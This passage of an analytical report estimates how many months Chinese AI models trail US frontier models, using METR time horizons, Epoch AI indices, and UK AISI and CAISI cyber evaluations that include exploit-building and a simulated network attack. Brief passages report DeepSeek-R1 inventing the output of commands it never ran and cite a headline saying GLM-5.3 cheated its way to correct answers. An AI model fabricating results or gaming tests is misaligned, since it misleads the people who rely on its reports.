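The gap in points grows by a fifth from the first definition to the last, but the lag in months does not change. The best Chinese models of those months scored between 146 and 152. The first US models to reach those scores were o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all widely available. A restricted model affects a backward-looking lag only when a Chinese model reaches a score that the restricted model reached first.

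Excluding restricted models immediately changes a forward-looking lag. scaling01's forecast gave a lag of 11 months for Mythos Preview, a restricted model. No model in Epoch AI's table had reached its estimated score of 161 by 28 May 2026, so excluding restricted models starts the wait at least 51 days later and cuts the forecast lag to at most 9.3 months. If Mythos Preview's score is instead 158, the bottom of scaling01's range, the wait starts only 16 days later, when GPT-5.5 reached that level. Restricted models also immediately affect the doubling-time rule.

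People choosing a model to use need to know how the widely available ones compare. A government that wants to know what each country's developers can build should also count restricted models, including any that Chinese developers are holding back. Counting restricted models only on the US side makes the gap look larger.

### Matching with a model that was never in front

A Chinese model may score nearly the same as a US model that was already behind the frontier when it was released. Measuring the lag from that US model's release date makes the estimate too short.

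Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145.60 in the May 2026 table. US models first passed that score in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, so the lag is 6.7 months. Comparing Kimi K2 Thinking with GPT-5 mini, which scores 145.59 and came out on 7 August 2025, would give a lag of only three months. But GPT-5 mini was not the US frontier when it came out. It was the small, cheap version of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on the same day and which scores 150.

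Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 causes the same problem for Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.60.

| US model compared with Kimi K2.6 | ECI | Leading when released? | Apparent lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152.58 | No | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 150.94 | No | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 | Yes | 5.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash has the closest score to Kimi K2.6's, but Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level a month before Gemini 3 Flash was released. Developers regularly release smaller models that match an earlier flagship's performance at a lower price. The release date of such a model shows when that performance became cheaper, but it is a poor guide to when the frontier reached it.

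First-to-cross avoids this error, as long as the data include the first US model to reach the score.

### What METR has measured

Comparisons of task horizons are limited mainly by how few Chinese models METR has tested. Its Chinese measurements run from Qwen2-72B to Kimi K2 Thinking, all on TH1.0. METR added Kimi K2 Thinking on 19 November 2025, and a copy of its page from August 2026 shows no later Chinese model. METR added eight newer US models between 19 November 2025 and the last entry in the log, on 8 May 2026.

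METR has limited capacity, so it prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI systems acting on their own. It also tests some models to answer research questions or out of curiosity. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

To test an open-weight model, METR also has to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and reliably and keeps none of the data, since some of the test tasks are private. This may have delayed testing of some Chinese models, but METR doesn't name any that it skipped for this reason. The page's examples of recent models without a time horizon, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, are all American. Missing measurements are a bigger problem for Chinese models, though, because METR has no recent measurements of any to use instead.

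One missing score in Epoch AI's October 2025 table added four months to the estimated lag. The best open-weight model with a score was DeepSeek-R1-0528, which was matched to o1, giving a first-to-cross lag of 10.5 months at the end of October. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking had been available since July but had no score yet. Once Epoch AI scored it, the match became o3, and the lag for the same day fell to 6.5 months.

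Epoch AI had warned that missing scores probably made the current gap look too large. It was right about that, but wrong about gpt-oss-120b, one of the models it expected to close the gap. Epoch AI thought gpt-oss-120b would probably beat DeepSeek-R1-0528, but it scored 2 points lower.

METR's data have the same problem on a larger scale. No Chinese model in the log had reached o3's horizon of 94 minutes by 8 May 2026, almost 13 months after o3's release. But METR had tested no Chinese models released since November 2025, so the log doesn't show that Chinese models were at least 13 months behind. On the ECI, Kimi K2.5 passed o3 on 27 January 2026, after 9.4 months. That makes a 13-month minimum hard to defend, although it doesn't prove that Kimi K2.5 could handle 94-minute software tasks.

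METR hasn't measured the recent GLM models, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3, so its data can't show whether the lag in task horizons has grown or shrunk since Kimi K2 Thinking. Any horizon quoted for these models, and any lag based on it, has to come from another evaluator's tests or from converting scores on a different benchmark.

Measuring one current Chinese model on TH1.1 would help a great deal. METR already has TH1.1 horizons for the leading US models, so it could match the Chinese model with them directly, provided the Chinese model's horizon came out below 16 hours.

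## Choosing the success rate: 50% or 80%

All the task-horizon lags so far use the 50% horizon. Switching to the 80% horizon lengthens Kimi K2 Thinking's first-to-cross lag from 6.7 to 8.4 months, but shortens DeepSeek-V3's from 6.2 to 3.5 months.

### Why the lag can change at all

Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, and its slope b links them:

h80 = h50 × 2^(−ln 4 / b)

The 4 comes from the odds of success at 80%, which are four to one. The ratio of a model's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon depends only on the slope, b. If every model had the same slope, moving from 50% to 80% would shrink all horizons by the same factor. The ratios between models would stay the same, so every rule for turning scores into months would give the same lag at both success rates. The lag can change only because some models have steeper curves than others.

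For example, Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have almost equal 50% horizons, at 58 and 56 minutes, but their slopes are about 0.61 and 0.73. Claude's success rate rises faster as tasks get shorter, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, compared with 12 for Kimi.

### Three Chinese models at both rates

On TH1.0, the US record for the 80% horizon rose from 3 minutes in June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 5 in September (o1-preview) and 6 in December (o1). In 2025 it reached 15 minutes in February (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 21 in April (o3) and 27 in August (GPT-5). The table matches each Chinese model with the first US model at or above its level.

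| Chinese model | 50% horizon (minutes) | US match at 50% | Lag at 50% (months) | 80% horizon (minutes) | US match at 80% | Lag at 80% (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 | 4 | o1-preview | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 32 | o1 | 5.7 | 4 | o1-preview | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 58 | o3 | 6.7 | 12 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4 |

The two DeepSeek models differ most. From V3 to R1-0528, released five months later, DeepSeek's 50% horizon grew by more than three quarters, but its 80% horizon stayed at about 4 minutes. On the fitted curves, R1-0528 has a 40% chance of success on one-hour tasks, compared with 25% for V3, but the two are level on four-minute tasks. Both therefore match the same US model at 80%, so the lag at that success rate grew by the full five months.

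Rounding to whole minutes can't change these matches, because no US record rounds to 4 or 12 minutes and each Chinese model therefore falls between two US records. Some online sources give Kimi K2 Thinking an 80% horizon of 15 minutes instead. If that were correct, Kimi would tie with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its lag would be either 8.4 or 6.7 months, depending on a difference of a few seconds.

Interpolation, which estimates when the frontier passed the exact level, shrinks two of the differences between the 50% and 80% lags. Kimi K2 Thinking's lag goes from 8.3 months at 50% to about 9.0 at 80%, and DeepSeek-V3's goes from 6.3 to about 4.7. Rounding matters more here, because V3's 80% lag could be anywhere from 3.5 to 6.2 months. R1-0528's lag still grows by 2.8 months, from 6.9 to 9.7.

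Under the doubling-time rule, Kimi K2 Thinking's lag is shorter at the 80% success rate than at 50%. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, the model led at 50% with a time horizon of 289 minutes. At 80%, its time horizon was only 27 minutes, no longer than GPT-5's, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max led with 32 minutes. With a doubling time of 109 days, Kimi K2 Thinking's lag is 8.3 months at 50% and 5.1 months at 80%.

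Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% does not consistently lengthen or shorten the lag. In the table, two lags grow and one shrinks, but this does not establish a pattern, because at least two of any three changes must go in the same direction. Two of the models also come from the same developer, and the average lag rises only from 6.2 months to 6.8. A fourth model, Qwen2-72B, trails by almost 15 months at both rates, because GPT-4 was the first US model to pass Qwen2-72B's level at each rate.

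### Are the slopes real?

The differences in slope may be mostly noise. In March 2026, METR compared ways of fitting the curve by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on those tasks. The fit that gave every model the same slope predicted best. A shared slope makes the lag the same at 50% and 80% by construction. But the comparison used US models on TH1.1, so it can't rule out that Chinese models have different slopes.

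The 80% horizons also changed more than the 50% horizons when the task suite changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon rose by 7% between TH1.0 and TH1.1, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but its 80% horizon fell from 15 minutes to 10. If its 80% horizon had been under 12 minutes on TH1.0, it would no longer have been the model matched to Kimi K2 Thinking, and Kimi's lag would have been 6.7 months at both success rates.

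Other statistical models avoid the choice of success rate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on a forum, uses a method from educational testing that gives each AI model a single ability score and lets the tasks differ in difficulty. An AI model with more ability has a longer horizon at every success rate, so the first US model to match a Chinese one is the same at 50% and 80%. CAISI's scores work in a similar way, which is why CAISI reports its 8-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro without a success rate.

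### What an 80% horizon rests on

The three Chinese models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 4 to 12 minutes, depending on the model, while their 50% horizons are between 18 minutes and an hour. Short tasks are easier to time, which should make the 80% horizon more reliable. But the fitted curve removes much of this advantage because it has only two parameters to cover tasks that take from one second to many hours.

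A model's results on long tasks therefore affect its 80% horizon. METR notes that when a model improves on tasks it solves only 20% of the time, its 80% horizon can fall, because the extra successes make the whole curve shallower. This might partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-0528 shows no gain over V3 at 80%. METR originally calculated the 80% horizon as a robustness check, and it recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

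Careless failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so a few failures make the fitted curve shallower. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. If only the trailing model has such failures, the lag at 80% will look longer even if both models handle harder tasks equally well.

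Errors in the task lengths also lower 80% horizons. A task that takes an hour but is rated at ten minutes adds unexpected failures among the short tasks, and these affect the 80% point more than overestimated tasks do. METR thinks correcting for this might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though it can't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase. If the correction were the same for every model, the lag wouldn't change.

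It is also unclear whether "80%" means an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or an average success rate of 80% over all tasks of that length, including unusually hard ones. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is about 21 minutes by the first definition and 0.8 minutes by the second. In the comments on the post, a METR researcher argued that METR's figure of 15 minutes is closer to the second definition. A statistician who works with METR had also used the second definition, but got 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the post's estimate was so low because it didn't distinguish tasks that people had completed from tasks whose lengths were only estimated.

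These disagreements affect the lag less than the horizons themselves, as long as every model's horizon comes from the same method. Comparing one group's 80% horizon for a Chinese model with another group's figure for a US model would not give a usable lag.

### Why METR stops at 80%

The formula gives a horizon for any success rate. For 99%, ln 4 becomes ln 99, which gives horizons of about 19 seconds for Kimi K2 Thinking and 2 seconds for DeepSeek-R1-0528. Kimi's 50% horizon is less than twice as long as R1-0528's, but its calculated 99% horizon is almost ten times as long. Nearly all of the tenfold difference comes from the slopes, which are the least certain part of the fit.

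METR does not report 99% horizons because they would depend on very short tasks, which are hard to design and time. METR estimates that measuring them would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than the whole current suite contains. Faulty tasks would also have to make up much less than 1% of the total. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

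### Running the Chinese model twice

Some users don't need a model to succeed on the first attempt. louismegatron argued that Chinese models could match their US rivals on METR's tasks simply by running twice, and still cost less. If a single run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is:

r = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model gets two independent runs at a task and only one has to succeed, it has a 50% chance of success where a single run has a 29% chance, and an 80% chance where a single run has a 55% chance. Kimi K2 Thinking's fitted curve gives it a 29% chance on tasks of about 158 minutes, so with two runs its 50% horizon would be about 158 minutes. That is longer than the 138 minutes of GPT-5, the US leader when Kimi came out, so Kimi's 6.7-month lag would disappear.

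The lag would return to 6.7 months if the US models also got two runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would rise to about 129 minutes and o3's to about 244, so o3 would again be the first US model above Kimi K2 Thinking. Giving only the Chinese model a second run makes sense for a buyer who compares what the same money can achieve, but it doesn't measure how long ago US developers could build a model as good as Kimi.

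The calculation also fails on its own terms, because runs on the same task are not independent. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and always failed another third. Suppose it has an even chance on each of the remaining tasks. One run then succeeds on 50% of all these tasks, and the formula predicts 75% for two runs. But a second run helps only with the mixed third, so the true figure is 58%, and even unlimited runs could not go above 67%. (Each "always" rests on a handful of runs, so a few of the failed tasks might eventually succumb.)

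louismegatron withdrew part of the argument after a commenter made the same objection. The per-task results for tasks over an hour showed that Kimi K2 Thinking almost always failed beyond a certain length, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes succeeded. Running Kimi again would do little for those tasks. louismegatron still expects repeated runs to help on tasks that both sides can solve, which is plausible, but this doesn't extend the Chinese model's reach to the tasks that separate it from its rivals.

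Someone also has to recognise the successful run. METR's scoring programs do this automatically, and a software team with thorough tests can come close. Without a reliable check, a user with one good and one bad answer has to choose between them, and choosing at random brings the success rate back down to p. louismegatron acknowledged that the method works only where results are easy to verify.

### Which rate for which question

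The 50% horizon suits questions about whether a model can do something at all. For example, a government worried about cyberattacks should care about a model that breaks in on half its attempts, because an attacker can often try again and will know when an attempt has worked. Even a success rate well below 50% might matter.

The 80% horizon is closer to what an employer needs when a failed attempt wastes time or a mistake is hard to spot, but it is still a low standard for many jobs. METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and neither horizon measures how far Chinese models trail at that level.

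The 50% figure is the better default for measuring the lag between countries because it depends less on the slope. The 80% figure may become more useful as models' 50% horizons become too long to measure. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is already too long for METR to measure reliably, but its 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, so a new Chinese model could be compared with it at 80%. The result would need a wide margin of error, since METR says other reasonable curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. If only one of the two models' horizons doubled, the lag would change by a full doubling time, or about 3 months at the TH1.1 rate since 2024.

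## Choosing the tasks: software, AI research and cyber suites

In early 2025, METR tested DeepSeek-V3 on two sets of tasks and got a different lag on each. On general autonomy tasks, which cover software, cybersecurity and machine learning, V3 was level with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model about 6 months older. On RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems, it was level with Claude 3 Opus, which was about 10 months older. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released less than a month after V3, shows a similar split.

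| Chinese model | US match on autonomy tasks | Lag (months) | US match on RE-Bench | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 6.2 | Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 4.3 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 8.3 |

Both models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because the same evaluator tested the same models within a few weeks. Moving from general tasks to AI research added about 4 months to each model's lag. In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, the headline figure for open-weight models is 7 months, which falls between R1's two lags.

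### Why AI research gave a longer lag

R1's autonomy suite had 76 tasks that take people between 5 minutes and 8 hours. Seven of them came from RE-Bench, so the two measures overlap a little. Each attempt either passed or failed.

METR tested AI research separately, using six of the RE-Bench problems and scoring how much the model improved a program. The starting version scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. Human experts averaged 0.64 after eight hours. With 16 hours per problem, R1 performed like an expert at the 28th percentile, and it needed those 16 hours to do about as well as OpenAI's o1 did in one hour.

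R1's 8.3-month lag on RE-Bench may be an underestimate. METR's summary describes R1 as comparable to GPT-4o, but R1 ranks below both GPT-4o and Claude 3 in the detailed results. If "Claude 3" means Claude 3 Opus, the US frontier had passed R1's level by March 2024, and the lag is at least 10.6 months.

The autonomy lag is also sensitive to small differences in horizon. V3's horizon on these tasks was just under 33 minutes and R1's was just over 35, and METR called R1 only marginally better. But that difference changed the match from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview, which came out 84 days later. R1 was also slightly better than o1-preview, so under the first-to-cross rule its match is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its lag is only 3.0 months.

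R1 would have looked much stronger on programming contests. In DeepSeek's own results, R1 beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, which both use contest problems, but by only 7 on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repairs. METR's tasks require a model to run commands, read the output and correct its mistakes. R1 sometimes made up the output of commands it had never run, and it often failed to fix its own bugs. METR suspected that some basic training for this kind of work would help R1 considerably.

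### When the horizon moves and the lag doesn't

METR's first report on DeepSeek-V3 gave it a horizon of 30 minutes, which the R1 report revised to just under 33. On TH1.0, the same model's horizon was 18 minutes, a drop of almost half, because METR had changed the tasks. The lag is still 6.2 months because the new tasks lowered the horizon of the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a similar proportion, so V3 still matches it.

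This only works if both models' horizons come from the same suite. Matching V3's 33-minute horizon from the R1 report against the TH1.0 horizons would shrink a lag of 6 months to three weeks, because the first US model at or above 33 minutes on TH1.0 is o1, released three weeks before V3.

The same mistake is easy to make with TH1.1, METR's current suite. METR built it from TH1.0 by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53 others. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, errors in the scoring program or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

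METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The table gives six of them.

| US model | TH1.0 horizon (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

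Horizon estimates fell for old models and rose for recent ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new evaluation software had little effect on these figures. On the enlarged suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

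TH1.1 has no Chinese models, perhaps partly because METR left out some models that were far behind the frontier when they came out. Kimi K2 Thinking therefore has only a TH1.0 horizon, which is 58 minutes. Comparing it with the TH1.1 horizons of US models overstates its lag by a month or more, because METR retested those models but not Kimi K2 Thinking. It falls just below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, and its first-to-cross lag rises from 6.7 months to 8.4. GPT-5's TH1.1 horizon of 214 minutes is 1.9 doublings above 58, compared with 1.25 doublings when both models are measured on TH1.0. Using each suite's own doubling time since 2024, the doubling-time rule then gives a lag of 5.5 months instead of 4.5.

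Its true lag on TH1.1 might be about the same as before. Its horizon would be 62 minutes if it rose by 7%, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, or 90 minutes if it rose by 55%, as GPT-5's did. o3 is the first US model to reach either level, so the first-to-cross lag would still be 6.7 months. The interpolated lag would be 8.3 months at 62 minutes and 7.4 months at 90.

The revision from TH1.0 to TH1.1 affects the doubling-time rule's estimates less than either of its changes would alone. It raises GPT-5's horizon from 2.5 to 3.6 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which would lengthen the estimated gap, but it also shortens the doubling time. Using doubling times since 2024, the rule puts the two models 142 days apart on TH1.0 and 163 on TH1.1. They were released 164 days apart, so TH1.1 is more accurate for this pair.

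### Short cyber tasks and a long simulated attack

Cyber evaluations allow a comparison of short and long tasks within one field. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on both. The closed models they matched are all American, so the lag between open and closed models is also a lag between China and the US.

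The short tests are 70 tasks that each cover a particular skill, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. UK AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit technical people who know little about security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, and its score is the average success rate.

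The long test is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. A model has to complete 32 steps in order, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model's score is the average number of steps it completed over 10 runs.

| Chinese model | US match on narrow tasks | Lag (months) | US match on the simulated attack | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
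| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least about 7 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on the simulated attack has no clear upper limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out 7 months before it and was not at the cyber frontier even then. A stronger US model may have passed V4 Pro's level earlier still, but the study doesn't identify one. UK AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2 on both tests but V4 Pro only on the narrow tasks. (The same headline calls this narrower than the 6 to 10 months UK AISI had measured for most of 2025.)

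The narrow-task result is better supported. When AISI repeated the comparison with its full suite of 96 tasks and a much larger computing allowance, both Chinese models matched the same US models as before. CAISI reached the same result for GLM-5.2 with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier.

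CAISI found a longer lag for GLM-5.2 outside cybersecurity. Across all its tests, including mathematics, science and software, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was about 6 months older. On a software test that CAISI wrote itself, GLM-5.2 scored well below Claude Opus 4.6, which put it more than 4 months behind. Combining the two institutes' results gives a similar pattern for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which trailed by 5 months on UK AISI's narrow tasks and about 8 months on CAISI's full set. In mid-2026, at least, these two models were closer to the frontier on short cyber tasks than in general.

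### Other cyber measures

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to 291 cyber tasks, using time estimates from ten security professionals. Open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. 4o4-ai, citing a summary by Jack Clark, reports that the open model used for this figure was Zhipu's GLM-5.

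The study's doubling time since 2024 is also 5.7 months. If Lyptus Research calculated the lag from its trend, GLM-5's horizon was about half the frontier's. On METR's tasks, the same ratio would mean a lag of only 2.9 months, the TH1.1 doubling time since 2024. For cyber tasks, UK AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. By the doubling-time rule, a Chinese model with half the leader's horizon could therefore be 3 to 8 months behind, depending on whose tasks and trend are used.

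Epoch AI's cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which, Epoch AI notes, measure how well a model builds exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). On 16 October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry reported for Epoch AI that the best open-weight model on this index, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier.

The cyber figure doesn't show that open-weight models are further behind in cyber than in general, even though it looks longer than the 4 months on Epoch AI's general index. The two figures differ in more than their tasks. The 4 months is an average for January to May 2026 under a lenient rule, and the first-to-cross rule gives 7.0 months for the same days. The cyber figure is for one later model. Epoch AI also found a lag of about 7 months on a very different test, in which models answer questions about photographs of IKEA furniture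 being assembled.

GLM-5.3 looks closer to the frontier when Anthropic counts only complete exploits. Anthropic ran the model on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. A difference of six could easily be chance. Mythos Preview came out on 7 April and GLM-5.3 in August, so the lag on this measure is 4 to 5 months. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, and used the results to warn about open-weight releases, so it would be useful for an independent evaluator to repeat the test.

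### Kimi K3: scores without a lag

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026 and published scores but no lag in months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports their scores for the 32-step attack and ExploitBench. The US average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models (average) |
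|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in the simulated attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe type of exploit, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

For the simulated attack, we have enough older US scores to convert these score gaps into a rough lag. GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps matched Claude Opus 4.5's, so the US frontier was at about 11 steps in November 2025. It had passed Kimi K3's 17 steps by 7 April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and those six runs alone bring its average to at least 19 steps. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so its lag is between 3.3 and 7.7 months.

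Counting completed attacks instead of average steps gives the low end of that range. Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its 10 runs. If Mythos Preview was the first closed model to finish, the lag is 3.3 months. Leaving out restricted models shortens the lag to 2.8 months, because GPT-5.5, which went on general sale on 23 April, also completed the attack. Kimi K3's one success could be luck, though, while the average uses all ten runs.

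The range of 3.3 to 7.7 months is longer than Kimi K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index, which was between 1.2 and 2.9 months depending on the rule, but it is compatible with the 4.4 to 6.1 months on the ECI. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is weaker in cyber because of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling one of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so few of the copied answers would cover such requests. This explanation is possible, but the accusation is unproven, and it isn't clear that Kimi K3 is unusually weak in cyber. The two institutes also call their results preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores come from several tests.

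### Do longer tasks show longer lags?

Four Chinese models have lag estimates on both a shorter and a longer set of tasks from the same evaluator, and all four were further behind on the longer set. The difference was about 4 months for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, between 2 and 3 months for GLM-5.2, and at least 2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

GLM-5.3 may fit the same pattern. Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks, tested it on 13 scenarios with many dependent stages, and it completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about 8 months before GLM-5.3. Irregular did not match the two models by score, so 8 months is only a rough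 estimate of the gap.

The pattern is weaker than it looks. Three of the four models with paired results come from DeepSeek, so it may reflect one company's weaknesses. METR's two suites differ in subject and scoring as well as length. GLM-5.2's longer lag on the simulated attack comes from a difference of one place in the order of US models. The model matched Claude Opus 4.5 there and Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks, and the whole difference in lag is the 73 days between those two releases.

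AISI has far fewer simulated attacks than narrow tasks, so it treats the attacks as weaker evidence, although its other simulated networks gave broadly similar results. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped. If step 12 needs a skill that GLM-5.2 lacks, the result is weak evidence about long tasks in general.

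A long chain of steps also exaggerates differences in score. Suppose every step succeeds with the same probability q and the first failure ends the run. The average number of steps completed out of 32 is then:

average steps = q × (1 − q^32) / (1 − q)

Kimi K3's 17 steps correspond to a success rate of about 96% per step, and the leading US models' 28.5 steps correspond to a rate of just over 99%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but a small difference in reliability still produces a large difference in the number of steps completed.

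This exaggeration can't lengthen the lag in months, because it doesn't change the order of the models. If the long simulated attack needed only the skills that the narrow tasks test, GLM-5.2 would have matched Claude Opus 4.6 again. It matched an older model instead, so either the attack also requires something else, such as planning, or the measurements are noisy.

Harder or longer tasks did not always mean a longer lag. GLM-5.2 lagged by 4 months on the narrow tasks at all four difficulty levels, from beginner to expert. On TH1.0, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking, though not DeepSeek-V3, were further behind at the 80% horizon than at the longer 50% horizon. But those horizons are all under an hour, so they can't show what happens over 20 hours.

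The lag probably grows on very long tasks, but there is too little evidence to say by how much. Kimi K3 could help test this. It reached step 17 of the simulated attack, well past the point where GLM-5.2 stalled, and UK AISI planned to evaluate it on the same basis as GLM-5.2, including on the narrow tasks, once Moonshot AI released the weights. If Kimi K3's lag turned out to be as long on the narrow tasks as on the attack, GLM-5.2's extra months of lag on the attack would look more like a weakness of that model than a general pattern on long tasks.

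## Public benchmarks, held-out benchmarks and how they are weighted

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and within about a week there were three estimates of its lag. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's paper, gives 3 to 6 months. CAISI measured about 8 months and added that DeepSeek's published results would imply only about 2. All three estimates are for the same model, so most of the difference comes from the choice and weighting of benchmarks.

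### CAISI's nine benchmarks

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the nine are held out: their tasks are not public, so models are less likely to have trained on them. One is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, though a few outside parties may have seen its tasks. The other is CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language.

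| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
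| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All | Combined score (points) | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

The combined score comes from a one-parameter item-response model, a method from exam statistics:

P(model i solves task j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − δj)))

Here θi is the model's ability and δj is the task's difficulty, which is each task's only parameter. CAISI estimates both from the models' results. On its published scale, each 200-point increase in ability triples the odds of success, so if V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has a chance of about 75% and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

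CAISI found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 8.6 months earlier. CAISI also fitted a trend line to each country's record-setting models, and the US line was roughly 8 months ahead. The gap of roughly 8 months therefore applies to Chinese models in general as well as to V4 Pro.

V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the US frontier gained about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. At that pace, an error of 28 points would change the estimated lag by less than a month.

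### What the weights do

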